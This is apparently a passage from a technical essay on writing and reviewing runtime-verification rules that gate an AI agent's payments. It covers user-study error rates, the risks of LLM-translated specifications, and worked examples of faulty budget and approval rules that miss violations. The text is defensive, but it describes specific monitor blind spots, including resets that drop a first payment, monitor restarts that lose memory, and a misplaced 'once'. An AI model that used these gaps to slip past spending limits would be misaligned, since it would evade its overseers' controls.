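People in all three groups were worse at writing formulas than at reading them. The most common writing error was a missing "always", either around the whole formula or around a part of it. MonPoly evaluates its formula at every event, and Lola does the same with a trigger, so neither needs an "always" around the whole formula. A rule writer can still leave out an inner "always".

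"Until" caused errors in both reading and writing. In LTL, "*p* until *q*" requires *q* to happen eventually, and many readers miss this. The LTL line in the payment example has this error. If the run contains neither an approval of A nor a payment to A, the rule has not been broken, but the formula is false because `approveA` never becomes true. The example copies a formula that Czepa and colleagues present as the correct version of "activity 2 must not happen unless activity 1 has already happened". Under their own definition of "until", the formula is wrong because it also requires activity 1 to happen. They also define a weaker "until" without this requirement, which would have been correct.

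Some readers instead add a condition, believing that *p* must become false when *q* becomes true. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "not(cookie) until homework-done". A child will expect a cookie after the homework, but the formula doesn't guarantee one.

None of these figures carries over directly to payment gates, which need operators about the past, but readers probably make the same mistakes there. `(not revoke(p)) since approve(p)` requires an earlier approval, and a reader who overlooks this will think it also holds for C, whose approval nobody gave or revoked. The word "once" is also ambiguous. "Pay once approved" could mean "pay as soon as the approval arrives" or "make one payment", while the operator only means that an approval happened at some point. Greenman and colleagues had a similar problem with an operator named "after",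 and their data suggest that renaming it "next_state" helped.

Another frequent error in the study was putting the right condition at the wrong moment. The summary of the reading results describes this as the most common error, but the accompanying counts show more misreadings of "until" (34, against 24 timing errors). Someone writing a Lola specification can make the same mistake by using an offset of -1 where they need the present value. These tests don't show how often that happens.

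*Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a later study by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, also covers the finite traces that monitors work with. Students on a specialised course got 21% to 25% of the written formulas wrong, and people at or connected to a research symposium on finite-trace logic got 34% wrong. The higher rate doesn't show that the symposium group knew less, because they had no preceding lecture, most answered during the event, and each saw only some of the questions. Beginners, who wrote ordinary LTL, got 63% to 66% wrong.

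Reviewing a rule also requires deciding whether it is good enough for its purpose. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) asked 62 people whether rules in signal temporal logic would keep an agent safe and let it finish a task in a simple capture-the-flag game. Mean accuracy was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Participants tended to approve whatever they saw, so they were less accurate on invalid rules than on valid ones. This bias is a problem for a payment gate, where a reviewer's main job is to catch invalid rules.

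Siu and colleagues conclude that nobody should assume formal specifications are readable without testing whether they are. This applies to stream equations too. None of these experiments tested Lola, RTLola or TeSSLa, so LTL's poor results don't show that these languages do better.

### Letting a language model write the rule

Many people will probably describe a rule in English and have a language model write the formal version. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025), a paper on combining runtime verification with language models, calls this a clear opportunity, because most industry requirements are written in ordinary language and translating them by hand is slow and error-prone. It cites Cohen and Peled, who used a loop of prompting and checking to get monitors from plain English. The paper says that constructing and enforcing the monitor should stay formal.

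The checking is necessary because a translation can parse and still mean the wrong thing. Dantas and colleagues describe high syntactic validity with low semantic correctness as the usual pattern. On one benchmark, only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. But the target language was PDDL, which describes planning problems through actions and their effects and is neither a temporal logic nor a stream language. Dantas and colleagues also rate most of the evidence in their review as very weak, so the exact percentages aren't very reliable.

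For stream languages, the Runtime Verification 2026 programme lists a talk on generating monitors from domain knowledge, but the entry includes no accuracy figures. The PDDL scores don't show whether models are better at writing Lola or MFOTL, but they are a reason to test the output in either case.

If a model translates "at most $200 a payee" with `>= 200` instead of `> 200`, the rule still parses and passes the type check, but running it on the payment trace is enough to find the error. At minute 20, the rule reports the $200 payment to D as a violation of the payee cap, although that payment breaks the session budget and not the cap.

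A missing call number in the MFOTL budget is harder to find, because it matters only when the agent repeats a payment. The payment trace contains no repeats, so the faulty rule gives the right answer at every event. The total after minute 8 is $450. If the agent then paid A $90 a second time, the total should rise to $540, but the faulty formula would leave it at $450 and report nothing.

The Lola budget rule can't have this error, but it can have others, such as a wrong default value. AgentLTL writes rules directly over tool signatures, which could keep a model from inventing event names but doesn't help with arithmetic.

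### Two faulty rules to review

Suppose one log now covers several sessions, and `start` is true at the first event of each. Approvals stay valid from one session to the next, while the budget starts again. A reviewer gets this equation:

```text
total  :=  if start then 0 else total[-1, 0] + amount
trigger total > 500
```

It looks right, and it is well-formed. It also gives the correct totals on the payment trace, whose first event is an approval. But the reset replaces the whole sum, including the current amount. If a session opens with a payment, that payment doesn't count:

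| Event | start | Correct total | Total in the faulty rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| pay(A,150) | true | 150 | 0 |
| pay(B,200) | false | 350 | 200 |
| pay(D,190) | false | 540, violation | 390 |

If the first payment were $10,000, the budget rule would not raise an alert. To find the error, a reviewer has to evaluate the equation at a first event with an amount above zero. They also have to know that the harness can produce such an event, which the equation doesn't show.

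An intermediate stream makes the mistake easier to see and probably harder to write:

```text
before  :=  if start then 0 else total[-1, 0]
total   :=  before + amount
```

The reset now affects only what the session has carried forward, and the addition happens at every event.

Defaults need the same attention. The 0 in `total[-1, 0]` is right if the monitor runs from the start of the session. If the monitor restarts after minute 8 and loses its memory, the total begins again from 0, although the agent has already spent $450. The payment to D then brings the total to $200, and the monitor raises no alarm. A reviewer can't find this problem by reading the equation, because the restart isn't part of it. MonPoly's sum would also be too low if MonPoly lost its stored payments.

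The second rule is the approval rule for payee C, first in its correct form and then with "once" in the wrong place:

```text
always (payC implies once approveC)
always once (payC implies approveC)
```

The faulty version looks for an event at which "payC implies approveC" was true. Any event other than a payment to C will do.

| Minute | Event | payC implies approveC | Faulty rule | Correct rule |
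|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | approve(A) | true | holds | holds |
| 1 | pay(A,120) | true | holds | holds |
| 8 | pay(C,60) | false | holds | violated |

At minute 8 the inner condition is correctly false, but "once" still uses the value from minute 0. The reviewer therefore has to examine an earlier event unrelated to C instead of the suspicious payment. If the faulty form covers all payees together, MonPoly's safe-range check should reject it, but DejaVu would accept it.

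Both faulty rules miss violations, so explanations attached to alarms don't help, because there is no alarm to explain. Showing the intermediate values does help, and it works for the logic as well once someone writes the subformulas as streams:

```text
inside  :=  (not payC) or approveC
ever    :=  inside or ever[-1, false]
trigger not ever
```

`ever` becomes true at minute 0 and can't become false again, because each new value includes the old one. A reviewer can see from this equation alone that the trigger can't fire after the first event of almost any run. Stream languages let authors name intermediate values such as `ever`. A temporal logic tool would have to display the value of each subformula to show the same thing, but its monitor already computes those values.

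People are fairly good at deciding whether a trace satisfies a formula, at least on small examples. In the finite-trace study by Greenman and colleagues, the specialised students got only 2% to 3% of these questions wrong, and the symposium group got 8% wrong. The beginners got 20% to 27% wrong, far less than when they wrote formulas. But the researchers chose those traces, whereas a reviewer has to find one that shows the mistake. The payment trace, for example, shows the misplaced "once" but not the misplaced reset.

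Before reviewers see the formula, it may help to ask them for one trace that the rule should accept and one that it should reject. Greenman and colleagues suspect that a similar request would have prevented some of the reading errors in their study, though they didn't test it. Asking for traces first would also counter reviewers' habit of approving whatever formula they are shown. For the budget rule, a careful reviewer might write down a session that starts with a payment above $500.

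Czepa and colleagues also mention using an EPL version of a rule to check whether an LTL formula is plausible. Each payment rule could likewise be written as both a formula and a set of stream equations, and a program could compare their verdicts on many generated traces. Any difference means that at least one version is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that both are right, especially if one language model wrote both from the same misreading of the English.
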